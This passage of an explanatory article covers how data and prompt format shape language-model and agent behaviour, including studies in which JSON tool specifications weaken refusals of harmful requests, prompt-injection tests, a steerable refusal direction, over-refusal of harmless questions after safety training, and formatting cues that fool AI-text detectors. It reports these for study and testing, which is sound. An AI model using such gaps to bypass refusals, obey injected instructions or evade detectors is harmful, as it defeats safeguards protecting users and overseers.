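| Steps | 1% errors per step | 2% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% succeed | 82% succeed |
| 50 | 61% succeed | 36% succeed |
| 100 | 37% succeed | 13% succeed |

A difference of one point in a single-step test can become a difference of 25 points over 50 steps. But this calculation depends heavily on errors at different steps being independent. If 1% of patients have a confusing record that the agent misreads at every step, and it reads all the others correctly, 99% of tasks succeed however long they are. The agent might also notice an error and correct it, which the formula doesn't account for.

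Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes models that make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the prompt. It estimates that 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, three agent benchmarks, resemble this pattern. These figures rest on subjective judgments about which steps were wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and finds that agents tend either to do fine or to go badly off course.

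### Misreading a format or following it

An agent that returns Stockholm instead of Helsinki has misread the data. Format might also lead an agent to trust a lactate value more because it came in JSON rather than plain text, even if it reads the value correctly. Kate, Kutschka, Patel and their colleagues measured whether models gave correct answers or wrote valid calls, so their results mostly concern misreading and miswriting.

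McMillan's results come closest to evidence that format acts as a cue. Some queries asked about a "customer state" without specifying whether this meant the customer's home address or the address of the transaction. With Markdown, 72% of models chose one particular interpretation, compared with 33% with YAML. Format influenced weaker models more, while Claude Opus 4.5's choice did not depend on it. The results cover only a few ambiguous queries and 11 models, and nothing shows that the models had learned to associate Markdown with either kind of address. They suggest, however, that format can influence a choice when the content leaves it open.

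Agents can also read a fact correctly and not act on it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as canceling the flight reservation of a customer named Sophia Silva. Two reservations matched the request, and the search tool either listed both or showed one and gave the total as 2. Either way, the agent had enough information to know it should check before canceling.

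Across 36 earlier models, agents went ahead in 20% of runs when they saw both records and in 54% when they saw one record and the count. Most of these models could report the count when asked about it separately, so they hadn't simply misread it. The two outputs also differ in content, since only the list includes the second reservation's details, but an agent could get those details with one more search.

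The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead in either case, and with the count they always looked up the second reservation. They were still sensitive to where a warning appeared. When the tool returned only the first match, they went ahead in 3 to 14% of runs if a note in the output warned that there might be others, and in 38 to 81% if only the tool specification mentioned that the search returned just the first match. The note was also more explicit, so position may not account for the whole difference.

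## Does structured formatting change what an agent agrees to do?

Structured formatting can change what an agent agrees to do, at least in small open models. In one study, Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent, and JSON tool specifications weakened its internal refusal signal the most. Notation seems to matter less in stronger models. One proposed explanation is that training on tool use turns JSON specifications into a cue to act, but the evidence is indirect. Instructions hidden in tool output misled agents less often when the output was in JSON or YAML, so structured formatting isn't always a risk.

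### The same request to a chatbot and to an agent

Suppose a hospital employee asks for a celebrity's blood tests out of curiosity. A chatbot can only reply in words, but an agent with the blood-test tool from the previous section could fetch the results. A model that refuses the request as a chatbot should also refuse it as an agent.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested this with 400 harmful requests from a benchmark of tool-use scenarios. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one as a similar but harmless request, and checked the results by hand. As a chatbot, the model being tested received its default system prompt and the request. As an agent, it also received a description of its role, instructions for calling tools, and the tool specifications. Llama 3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 58% as a chatbot to 3% as an agent.

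Other studies found a similar gap between what models refuse in text and what they do with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), six frontier models attempted forbidden tool calls despite refusing harmful requests in text. The wording of the system prompt changed the safety of their calls by 21 to 57 points, so notation is not the only factor.

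The gap can be much smaller than in Llama 3.1-8B. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests about images, with and without tools such as zooming. Tools raised the share of requests the models failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 14.6% to 16.8%.

### A refusal signal inside the model

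Pan and colleagues looked inside three small models to find out which part of the agent's prompt was responsible. For each model, they averaged the numbers it uses internally to represent harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, r, is the *refusal direction*. Earlier research had found that pushing a model's numbers along this direction can make it refuse, and that pushing the other way can stop it from refusing.

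A new request, represented by the list of numbers h, then gets a refusal score:

s = (h · r) / |r|

The score is higher when h points further in the refusal direction. The AUC measures how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Pan and colleagues calculated r from chatbot prompts, using 70% of the request pairs, and measured the AUC on the remaining 30%. The second, third and fourth rows of the table each add something to the row above.

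| Prompt | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompt | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With the agent's role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With instructions for calling tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With JSON specifications added (the full agent prompt) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chatbot with added text, as long as the agent's prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

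The average fall from the first row to the fourth is 0.136. Pan and colleagues attribute all of it to the specifications, but the step that adds them accounts for 0.10, or about three-quarters. That step is still the largest in all three models. Length explains little of the fall for Llama and Mistral, but about 30% of it for Qwen.

A model may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests even when its AUC is lower. Recalculating the refusal direction from agent prompts raised Llama's AUC from 0.740 to 0.834, so about half of the loss came from the signal pointing in a different direction.

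A model can also represent a request as harmful and still carry it out. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in 84 of 138 cases, even though harmful requests could still be identified from the models' internal activations. The AUCs in the table can therefore help locate where a problem starts, but they don't measure refusal rates.

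### Separating the notation from the meaning

A tool specification conveys what a tool does, and it does so in a particular notation. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues rewrote the specifications as plain text. Here is the hospital's blood-test tool in both forms:

```
{"name": "get_labs", "description": "Returns a patient's latest blood tests", "parameters": {"patient_id": "string"}}
```

```
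get_labs(patient_id)
- Returns a patient's latest blood tests.
- patient_id: the patient's ID number
```

They also did the reverse, keeping the JSON but replacing the names and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense words.

| Specifications | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

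Plain text recovered 78% of the lost AUC for Llama and Mistral and 51% for Qwen. Removing the meaning recovered little or nothing. This is good evidence that the notation weakens the signal, regardless of what the tools do. The plain text leaves out some details, such as each argument's data type and whether it is required, but these have little to do with whether a request is harmful.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the change inside Llama affects what it does. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal numbers between JSON and plain-text specifications, then subtracted it while Llama handled harmful requests as an agent. At moderate strength, this raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and lowered harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. The remaining 7.5% of outputs were unusable. At twice the strength, 77.5% were unusable. The result at moderate strength shows that the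 internal change contributes to harmful calls. The test covered only harmful requests, so it is unclear whether Llama also began refusing harmless ones.

Gupta and colleagues had less success with a similar intervention. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. In Llama 3.1-70B, the signal didn't measurably weaken, yet the model made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat. The refusal signal is therefore only part of the explanation. The researchers also changed the wording of the requests when they added tools, so they can't isolate the effect of the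 specifications.

### Judging requests from plain text

Because most agent software needs JSON specifications, Pan and colleagues' safeguard, SafeKeep, uses both notations:

1. Give the model the request with plain-text specifications, and ask whether carrying it out would be unsafe.
2. If the answer is no, pass the request to the ordinary agent with its JSON specifications.
3. If the answer is yes, block the tools and start the model's reply with a refusal, which it then completes.

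It raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones.

Asking a model to stop and judge a request might help whatever the notation, so Pan and colleagues also tested a version that kept the JSON specifications in step 1. With that version, models refused 45.0% of harmful requests on average. The table shows the results for each model. The last three columns are calculated from the reported overall accuracies, assuming that a response to a harmful request counts as correct only if it is a refusal.

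| Model | Harmful refused, no safeguard | Harmful refused, JSON judge | Harmful refused, SafeKeep | Harmless handled correctly, no safeguard | Harmless handled correctly, JSON judge | Harmless handled correctly, SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5% | 6% | 72% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 37% | 73% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40% | 71% | 80% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
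| GPT-5.4 mini | 39% | 66% | 57% | 94% | 57% | 87% |

Most of the advantage of plain text comes from the two 8-billion-parameter models. Switching the judge from JSON to plain text raised the refusal rate by 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash and lowered it by 9 points for GPT-5.4 mini. But with JSON, GPT-5.4 mini also failed on 43% of the harmless requests, compared with 13% for SafeKeep. Plain text helped it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it refused fewer of the harmful ones.

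Pan and colleagues say that SafeKeep largely preserves the agents' ability to handle tasks, because overall accuracy rose for every model. But overall accuracy counts both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. On harmless requests alone, the average fell from about 98% to 89%, a drop that hospital staff would notice if they relied on the agent all day.

They also tested *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in data that it will read, such as an email or a web page. SafeKeep lowered the average success rate of these attacks from 25.6% to 2.5%. GPT-5.4 mini resisted all of the attacks even without SafeKeep. The test counted an output as valid if the software could parse it, so it doesn't show how often the agents still completed the user's task.

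### Are specifications a cue to act?

Pan and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training. Models learn to use tools from many examples in which a JSON specification is followed by a tool call. A model might learn to associate the notation with acting, and that association could compete with its tendency to refuse. If so, the specification would work much like a format shortcut, with the model responding to the notation instead of judging the request.

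They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. Every model they examined had already been trained by its developer, so they had no version without tool training for comparison. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tool calls, using JSON specifications for one copy and another notation for the other. If the explanation is right, each copy's refusal rate should fall most with the notation it was trained on.

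Several results fit the idea that training makes models more inclined to act. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes a built-in bias towards calling tools when no call is needed. Both concern harmless tasks, and neither isolates the effect of notation. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) varied the notation and found that training fixed a model's trouble with one version of a schema only if the training data included that version. This supports a link between training and particular notations, but the finding concerns task success, not refusals.

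Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning models on agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. But fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal anyway, as the 84 cases above show, so this result doesn't establish that tools, let alone JSON, caused the change.

Takehi and colleagues suggest a rival explanation, that a harmful request gets buried as tool outputs accumulate and the model concentrates on describing those outputs instead of on safety. On requests that each model had refused without tools, the tool-using version almost always refused too if it made no calls, and its failures rose with each additional call. Repeating the original request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%. If the specifications alone caused the failures, more should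 have occurred before any call. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model may call more tools on requests that it is already inclined to help with.

### Less varied answers in JSON

In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) studied the effect of answer format by giving each model 31 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree". The models answered each prompt four times as a single word and four times in each of several formats.

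Parikh scored each answer by how unexpected it was, given the other models' answers. If a share p of those answers is the same, the score in bits is approximately

−log₂(p).

An answer scores higher the rarer it is among the other models' replies, with 1 bit for an answer that makes up half of them and 3 bits for one that makes up an eighth. Plain answers averaged 1.80 bits and JSON answers averaged 1.58. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

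The table shows the average change from plain text, counting only models that reliably followed each format.

| Format of the answer | Change in bits |
|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 |
| XML | −0.23 |
| YAML | −0.09 |
| CSV | −0.09 |
| Square brackets | +0.13 |

The changes for YAML and CSV were not statistically significant. Models often have to write JSON and XML when they call tools, but mostly just read YAML and CSV. Parikh therefore argues that training on tool use is probably the main cause. But on the prompt to pick any word, YAML concentrated the answers as much as JSON did. Parikh concludes that ordinary training text also contributes, and that a study of outputs alone can't fully separate the two causes.

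Answers were less varied in JSON mostly because different models gave the same answers. Each model repeated itself only slightly more often in JSON than in plain text, and only six of the 44 models changed significantly individually.

This study compares several structured formats and finds the clearest effects in those used for tool calls, which fits the idea that models treat specifications as a cue to act. But it involved no tools or harmful requests, and naming oak instead of willow is very different from agreeing to a harmful task. Pan and colleagues measured refusal, but compared JSON only with plain text. Neither study compared models before and after tool training. Testing YAML specifications on harmful requests would connect the two studies. If tool training is the cause, YAML should weaken refusal less than JSON in models trained mainly on JSON.

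### Why structured tool output can be safer

Mou, Yang and colleagues' *ToolHazard* (2026) found that structure had the opposite effect. It tested agents carrying out long tasks for a user in simulated environments, with an attacker's instructions hidden in the data that tools returned. The attacks succeeded substantially more often when the tools returned free text than when they returned JSON or YAML.

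Mou and colleagues suggest that free text has no clear boundaries, so a model is more likely to treat an inserted sentence as an instruction. In JSON, the same sentence is inside a named field, such as a comment on an order, which marks it as part of the data. They call this a hypothesis, and their comparison doesn't test it separately.

The two findings need not conflict, because they concern different parts of the tool loop. In Pan and colleagues' main tests, the JSON was in the specifications and the danger came from the user's request, whereas in ToolHazard the JSON was in the returned data and the user's request was harmless. JSON that describes an available action could encourage a model to act, while JSON around a returned value could help the model recognise that value as data. The hospital could follow both findings by using plain-text specifications to judge requests and having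 its tools return JSON, although neither study tested that combination.

In ToolHazard, attacks through JSON output did not succeed more often than attacks through free text. This also makes it less likely that JSON of any kind in the prompt makes a model more inclined to act, which is a broad version of the cue explanation. A narrower version, in which only tool specifications have this effect, still fits both studies.

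### Refusals that depend on a template

Safety training can tie a model's behaviour to a format. Chat software wraps each message in a *chat template*, a set of markers that show whose turn it is and where the model's answer begins. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on identical requests with and without these markers.

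One 7-billion-parameter model resisted 99.0% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark with the template and 77.7% without it. The table shows the average drop across three benchmarks, in percentage points, for standard training and for the researchers' method.

| Model | Before safety training | Standard fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with DeShortcut-Align | Standard reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with DeShortcut-Align |
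|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 5.4 |

For the two DeepSeek models, the dependence appeared during safety training. Qwen3-4B already had most of it, perhaps from its developer's own training.

The main remedy is *consistency training*. For each harmful request x with a safe answer y, the model processes the request twice, and the second time the researchers block its attention to the template's markers. During fine-tuning, the loss is

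loss = ℓ(y | x) + 0.5 × ℓ(y | x without the template).

The second term penalizes the model if it gives the safe answer only when it can use the markers. Adding only this term cut the 7B model's average drop after fine-tuning from 12.8 points to 4.8. The full method also adds harmless requests that contain alarming words such as "exploit", so that the model doesn't learn to refuse because of the words alone. The 7B model refused 74% of harmless test questions after standard reinforcement learning and 31% after the full method.

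The gap can shrink without the model becoming safer. On one benchmark, the fine-tuned 7B model's gap disappeared because its success rate with the template fell from 84.8% to 76.0%, while its rate without the template stayed at about 77%. The new method did bring a real improvement on another benchmark, where the success rate without the template was 96.5%, compared with 77.7% after standard training. It also halved the average gap in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, over three training runs.

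Training on harmless instructions can also change how often a model refuses, depending on whether the training uses the chat template. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones on ordinary instructions, then tested them all with the template. On one benchmark, Gemma-2-2B's compliance with harmful requests rose by 35 percentage points after training with the template, but by only 3 points after training without it. The large increase appeared only when both the small model and the larger one used the template during training.

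These template results suggest another explanation for what Pan and colleagues found. If a model learns to refuse mainly in ordinary chats, it may refuse less when a block of JSON makes the prompt look less like a chat. Adding JSON that describes no tools, such as our patient's record, to a harmful request would help distinguish the two explanations. Refusal should stay mostly intact if tool specifications are a cue to act, but weaken if it depends on the prompt looking like a chat. Pan and colleagues' length control doesn't distinguish them, because the added text consisted of role descriptions, not JSON.

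## How can format-driven behaviour be caught?

The basic test for format sensitivity is to write the same records in a different format, run the model again, and count how many more decisions change than when the original prompt is repeated. This test can miss a format shortcut if the new format leaves the cue in place, so finding one takes tests that separate a record's presentation from its content. Hospitals and banks also need to keep testing after deployment, because templates, models and software change.

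### Testing without an answer key

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is. *Metamorphic testing* lets them test the program anyway, by running it on related inputs and checking that the outputs are related in the expected way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the method, calls the expected relationship a *metamorphic relation*. One example is the invariance requirement, that two serializations of the same record should get the same answer, whatever the right answer is.

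A hospital can therefore test a model on last week's patients before it knows which of them needed intensive care. For the same reason, *LLMORPH* (2026), which automates metamorphic tests for language models, needs no labeled data.

The weak point of this method is that rewriting can change the correct answer. In one of the survey's examples, "The movie is good" becomes "The movie is excellent", and the predicted sentiment should stay the same. That works if the only labels are positive and negative, but LLMORPH also covers sentiment on a continuous scale, where "excellent" should score higher than "good". A model that changed its answer there would be right. Records are easier to rewrite safely than prose, because ordinary software can check whether the data have changed.

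### The procedure

1. List the changes that should not matter for the task. For our emergency patient, these include the order of her fields and the choice between JSON and a key-value list. The order of two lactate readings without timestamps does not belong on the list, because it carries information.
2. Convert each rewritten text back into fields and compare them with the original record. This is a *round trip*.
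3. Run the original prompts twice without changing anything.
4. Make one change at a time, using the same records, model version and settings. Run each new version twice as well.
5. For each record, note whether the decision changed on repetition and whether it changed with the format.

The round-trip check has to compare values, not just characters. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, changed the layout of scientific abstracts and confirmed that each text kept the same letters and digits in the same order. That is sensible for prose, but it would treat a temperature of 38.4 as equal to 384. In a patient record, the check also has to distinguish a null from an empty string and from the word "missing". The round-trip check would catch a sentence template that turned "History of diabetes: No" into "The patient has diabetes".

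Answers that the scoring program can't interpret need their own category. If a model replies in an unexpected style and the program counts the reply as a "no", the test will record a change of decision that didn't happen.

### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose the hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients. Repeating the prompts as lists changes 20 predictions, and rewriting the records as JSON changes 70. The excess is

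(70 − 20) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points.

A confidence interval for this excess needs paired data, meaning both results for every patient. The totals alone don't show how many patients changed both times. Here is one possibility:

| | Changed in JSON | Same in JSON | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on repetition | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Same on repetition | 55 | 925 | 980 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

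Let j be the number of patients who changed only in JSON (55), k the number who changed only on repetition (5), and n the total. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

(j − k)/n ± 1.96 × √(j + k − (j − k)²/n) / n,

which gives 5.0 ± 1.5 points. If no patient had changed both times, j would be 70 and k would be 20. The excess would still be 5 points, but the margin would widen to 1.8.

The *bootstrap* gives an interval without this formula. It draws 1,000 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, then recalculates the excess, and repeats both steps thousands of times. Each draw has to keep all of a patient's runs together. If some patients were admitted several times, it should also keep each patient's admissions together.

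The calculation so far assumes that JSON prompts are as repeatable as lists, which may be wrong. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge which of two models had answered each of 500 prompts better. Rerunning the judge with the standard instructions changed 21.2% of the outcomes, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Rerunning it with instructions that asked for only the verdict changed 5.6%. Repeatability also varies between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judge models ten times each on the same comparisons and found flip rates of 6 to 8% for one and about 3% for the other.

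Yorke therefore subtracts the average of the two formats' own repeat rates:

excess = changes between formats − ½ × (changes on repeating the first + changes on repeating the second).

Between her two sets of instructions, 41.6% of outcomes changed. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves an excess of 41.6 − ½ × (21.2 + 5.6) = 28.2 points. Subtracting only the first rate would leave about 20 points, and only the second would leave 36. The shorter instructions also dropped some guidance, so format alone didn't cause the 28-point excess. If repeating our hospital's JSON prompts changed 40 predictions, the hospital's excess would fall from 5 points to 4.

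There is a good reason to use the average. Suppose a model predicts intensive care for a patient with probability p when her record is a list and q when it is JSON. Two list runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two JSON runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

(p − q)².

The excess is therefore zero only if the format leaves every patient's probability unchanged. But squaring makes small shifts hard to detect. If JSON raises a patient's probability of a "yes" from 50% to 60%, the excess is only 0.01, or one extra flip per 100 such patients. If the model's probabilities are available, comparing them directly is much more sensitive than counting flips.

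### What accuracy would miss

Suppose 36 of the 70 changed predictions go from right to wrong and 34 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, a change that is easily missed. *McNemar's test*, the usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers, compares the 36 with the 34, and the difference is not significant. The test measures whether the changes favour one format, so a null result doesn't mean that few decisions changed.

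Real changes often cancel out in this way. When Yorke repeated the standard instructions, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score moved by about one point. In *RoTA*'s test with both rows and columns shuffled, accuracy fell by 8 points, but 45% of the answers changed.

Some measures of robustness for agents also miss changes that cancel out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by reordering JSON fields, changing date formats and renaming tool parameters. It divides the agent's success rate after these changes by its rate before, and caps the result at 1. An agent that fails 20 tasks it used to complete, and completes 20 it used to fail, gets a perfect score. Comparing outcomes task by task would reveal all 40 changes.

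*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) made this kind of comparison, using three unchanged runs as the baseline and then changing how the agents' computer environment looked. The share of tasks that a Claude model completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The change in this share was statistically significant for Claude but not for GPT-5 or Kimi.

A low flip rate isn't enough either, since a model that always answers "no" never changes its answer. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested a method in which a model answers a multiple-choice question without seeing the options, and software then picks the most similar option. Reordering the options can't affect this method, so its flip rate is zero, but it was much less accurate than ordinary prompting. A useful test report therefore gives both the flip rate and the accuracy.

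### FormatSpread

Even a short record has more possible formats than is practical to test. If our patient's fields can have three capitalization styles, five separators between name and value, and four ways of joining one field to the next, there are 60 formats. Combining these with the 120 possible field orders gives 7,200 versions of each record, so testing them all for 1,000 patients would take 7.2 million model calls.

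Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, developed FormatSpread to search such a space systematically. It starts with a *grammar*, a set of rules that generates every permitted format. A basic field has a name, a separator and a value, and the rules vary the capitals, the separators, the spacing between fields and the numbering of lists. These are three versions of one field:

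```
heart rate: 112
HEART RATE - 112
Heart Rate:: 112
```

The grammar never changes the words in a field's name or the order of the fields, so its formats should all mean the same thing. A test for records would also have to include reordered fields and notations such as JSON.

FormatSpread then estimates the *spread*, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Testing every format equally would use most of the tests on formats that are neither best nor worst, so it uses *Thompson sampling*. For each format, the program keeps a count of right and wrong answers and draws a random accuracy that is plausible given those counts. It tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples, updates the counts and repeats. Untested formats have a wide range of plausible accuracies, so they can still draw high enough to be tested. After using half its budget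 to look for the best format, the program looks for the worst.

With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling came within 1 percentage point of the true spread on average. Splitting the same number of evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points.

Across 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points with only ten random formats per task. With 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56, and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a maximum of 88. On a task about classifying stereotypes, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points in a different format.

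### Newer models and stricter scoring

Later studies suggest that some of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions scored with a conventional automatic method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

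Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. Their evidence supports this better for average accuracy than for individual answers. They had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. They didn't repeat the prompts unchanged, so some of this variation may be due to chance. The pattern resembles the October 2026 results on column order, in which decisions changed much more than accuracy did.

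In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) found much larger gaps when prompts asked for answers in different formats. Across seven tasks, the average gap between the best and worst format was 76 points for Phi-4 but only 2 points for the larger Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of the difference came from answers that the scoring software couldn't read. When Phi-4 had to answer in JSON, it usually put the JSON inside a Markdown code block, and the software could read only 2.8% of its answers. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which left little room for reasoning in the format that asked for it first.

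An unreadable answer is a real failure if the hospital's software would reject it too. A better parser or a stricter output setting would fix that, but neither would make a model understand JSON records as well as lists.

### Average formats and worst formats

A hospital that wants to know how a routine software change might affect its model should test the formats it is likely to use and average the results. If it wants to know how badly the model could fail, it should search for the worst format. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly suggests using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

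An average can hide one dangerous format. If 59 formats each change 1% of decisions and one more changes 61%, the average is 2%. A worst-case search should find that format, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that every format is safe.

The search is also difficult because small improvements don't reliably lead towards the best or worst format. Sclar and colleagues changed one feature of a format and then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is what they would expect if the three formats were in random order. Dong and colleagues' search for harmful table orders avoids this problem by using the model's internal calculations, but it needs access to the weights.

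The worst format found in a search scores badly partly by chance, as does the worst of 20 table orders. To correct for this, the hospital can search on 500 patients and then measure that format on another 500. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises using separate data for the final result when tuning prompts.

### Does the presentation predict the label?

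A *format-only baseline* removes the content of the records to look for cues that reordering can miss, such as the curly bracket. For our patient, it would blank out the values but keep the field names, order, gaps and length:

```
{"age": ##, "sex": "######", "heart rate": ###, "lactate": null, "temperature": ####}
```

The hospital trains a simple classifier to predict intensive care from these skeletons and tests it on new ones. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means the presentation predicts the label. In the two-hospital example, the bracket alone would give an AUC of 0.75.

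The method adapts an older one from research on whether one sentence follows from another. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) recounts how researchers found that classifiers could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, because the datasets contained cues that made the first unnecessary.

Blanking a value can still leave medical information in the record. The three marks after "heart rate" show that it is at least 100. A second version with fixed-length placeholders would remove this clue, and the hospital could then add the total length back as a separate feature. The null may also reflect a doctor's decision not to order a lactate test. Testing the notation, gaps and length separately helps show whether the baseline relies on a formatting cue or a trace of medical judgment.

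Voznyuk and Grabovoy found a formatting cue in datasets for training detectors of AI-written text. In three collections of preprint abstracts, most human-written texts kept the line breaks of their original files, while many machine-written ones were a single block. Four features (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.94 or more. In three other collections of abstracts, the same features had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.55.

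These results show only that a cue is *available*. They come from the data and a simple classifier, so they would be the same even if every detector ignored line breaks.

### Does the model follow the presentation?

A *cue-conflict test* shows whether a model *uses* the cue, by pairing the content of one class with the presentation of the other. The hospital would rewrite the JSON records of patients who needed intensive care as lists, and the lists of patients who didn't as JSON. Suppose the model's average predicted risks are as follows:

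| Patients | As JSON | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Needed intensive care | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Did not need it | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Changing a list to JSON raises the predicted risk by 0.20 in both rows. The predicted risk differs between the two groups of patients by 0.24 in both columns. The prediction therefore depends on the format almost as much as on the content.

The test needs a control, because any change to the text might affect the model's output. Voznyuk and Grabovoy made two versions of machine-written abstracts without changing a word. One had the line breaks and punctuation style of human-written abstracts, and the other, the placebo, had the usual style of machine-written ones. The table shows how much more the human style affected three public detectors than the placebo did, averaged over the three collections.

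| Detector | Correct decisions reversed, beyond the placebo | Fall in the "machine-written" score, beyond the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Detector released with the HC3 dataset | 49% | 0.225 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 31% | 0.132 |
| RADAR | 12% | −0.004 |

The first two detectors clearly use the formatting. RADAR's two results seem to conflict because the first counts only the machine-written abstracts that RADAR had identified correctly (27% of them). Its verdicts on those abstracts may be unusually easy to change. The second result covers all the machine-written abstracts and shows no effect, so a cue-conflict test should include records that the model got wrong.

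Another collection served as a further check because its line breaks appeared mostly in the machine-written texts. The HC3 detector's behaviour reversed as expected, with the machine style flipping 41.8% of its correct decisions and the human style flipping 7.9%.

The test should also change the format in both directions. Giving human-written texts the machine style flipped at most 2% of any detector's correct decisions. The detectors used line breaks as evidence of a human author, but not their absence as evidence of a machine. A hospital that only rewrote its lists as JSON could miss a shortcut that appears only when JSON is rewritten as lists.

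None of these detectors had been trained on the collections in the test, so the results don't show where the detectors learned the cue. If the hospital fine-tuned a model itself, running the same test before and after fine-tuning would show whether the model learned the shortcut from the hospital's data.

### A template or hospital the model has never seen

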